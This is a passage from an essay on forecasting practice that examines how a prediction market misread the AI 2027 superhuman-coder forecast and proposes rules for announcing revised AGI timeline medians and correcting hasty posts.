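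A fixed question can still misstate the forecast it is meant to test. One prediction market, *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025), asked whether AI would surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027. The graph on the *AI 2027* website put the superhuman coder two months later, in March 2027. Nine days after the scenario came out, the market's creator also clarified that AI would have to be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, apart from AI research. That includes designing and monitoring systems, which goes well beyond finishing coding tasks quickly. If the market resolves to "no", that will show only that a stronger claim than the team's was false. The market's probability also deserves little weight, since a single bet of 10 units of the site's own currency moved it from 39% to 45%.

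Forecasters could make this easier by publishing their own grading rules with each forecast. A record-keeper who wanted to use a different rule would then have to explain why.

### Tired readers and hasty posts

If forecasters announced every small change, most people would soon stop reading the notices. One solution is to publish a notice only when a median has moved by more than six months and leave smaller changes for the next review. The forecaster should measure the change from the last announced median, because small steps add up. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from the end of 2029 to "around 2030", and in January 2026 it moved to December 2030. Neither step was more than about six months, but together they came to almost a year.

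In the nineteen months after *AI 2027* came out, he would have published about four notices under this rule, in August 2025 and January, April and November 2026. The team described its August 2026 change as slight, so the regular review would have been enough that month. Four notices seem manageable for readers. Six months is an arbitrary limit, and a forecaster with a median in the 2060s could reasonably choose a longer one.

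Publishing quickly carries a different risk, because more people usually see the first version of a claim than see its correction. Lifland and colleagues opened their November post by saying they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, thought it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions, and asked readers to report any they found. The warning was honest, and waiting a month would have had its own drawbacks if the forecast was right. But nothing in the title showed that the analysis was provisional.

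Forecasters can respond quickly to important new evidence without publishing unchecked models. They can borrow the expression of concern and put one line on the old forecast, such as "We think this date is now too late and will publish a new one by 1 December." Readers then know not to rely on the old number, and the forecaster has time to check the new one. When METR's report came out on 5 November, the team could have added a line like this to the August forecast in minutes, then spent more than five days on the analysis that replaced it.
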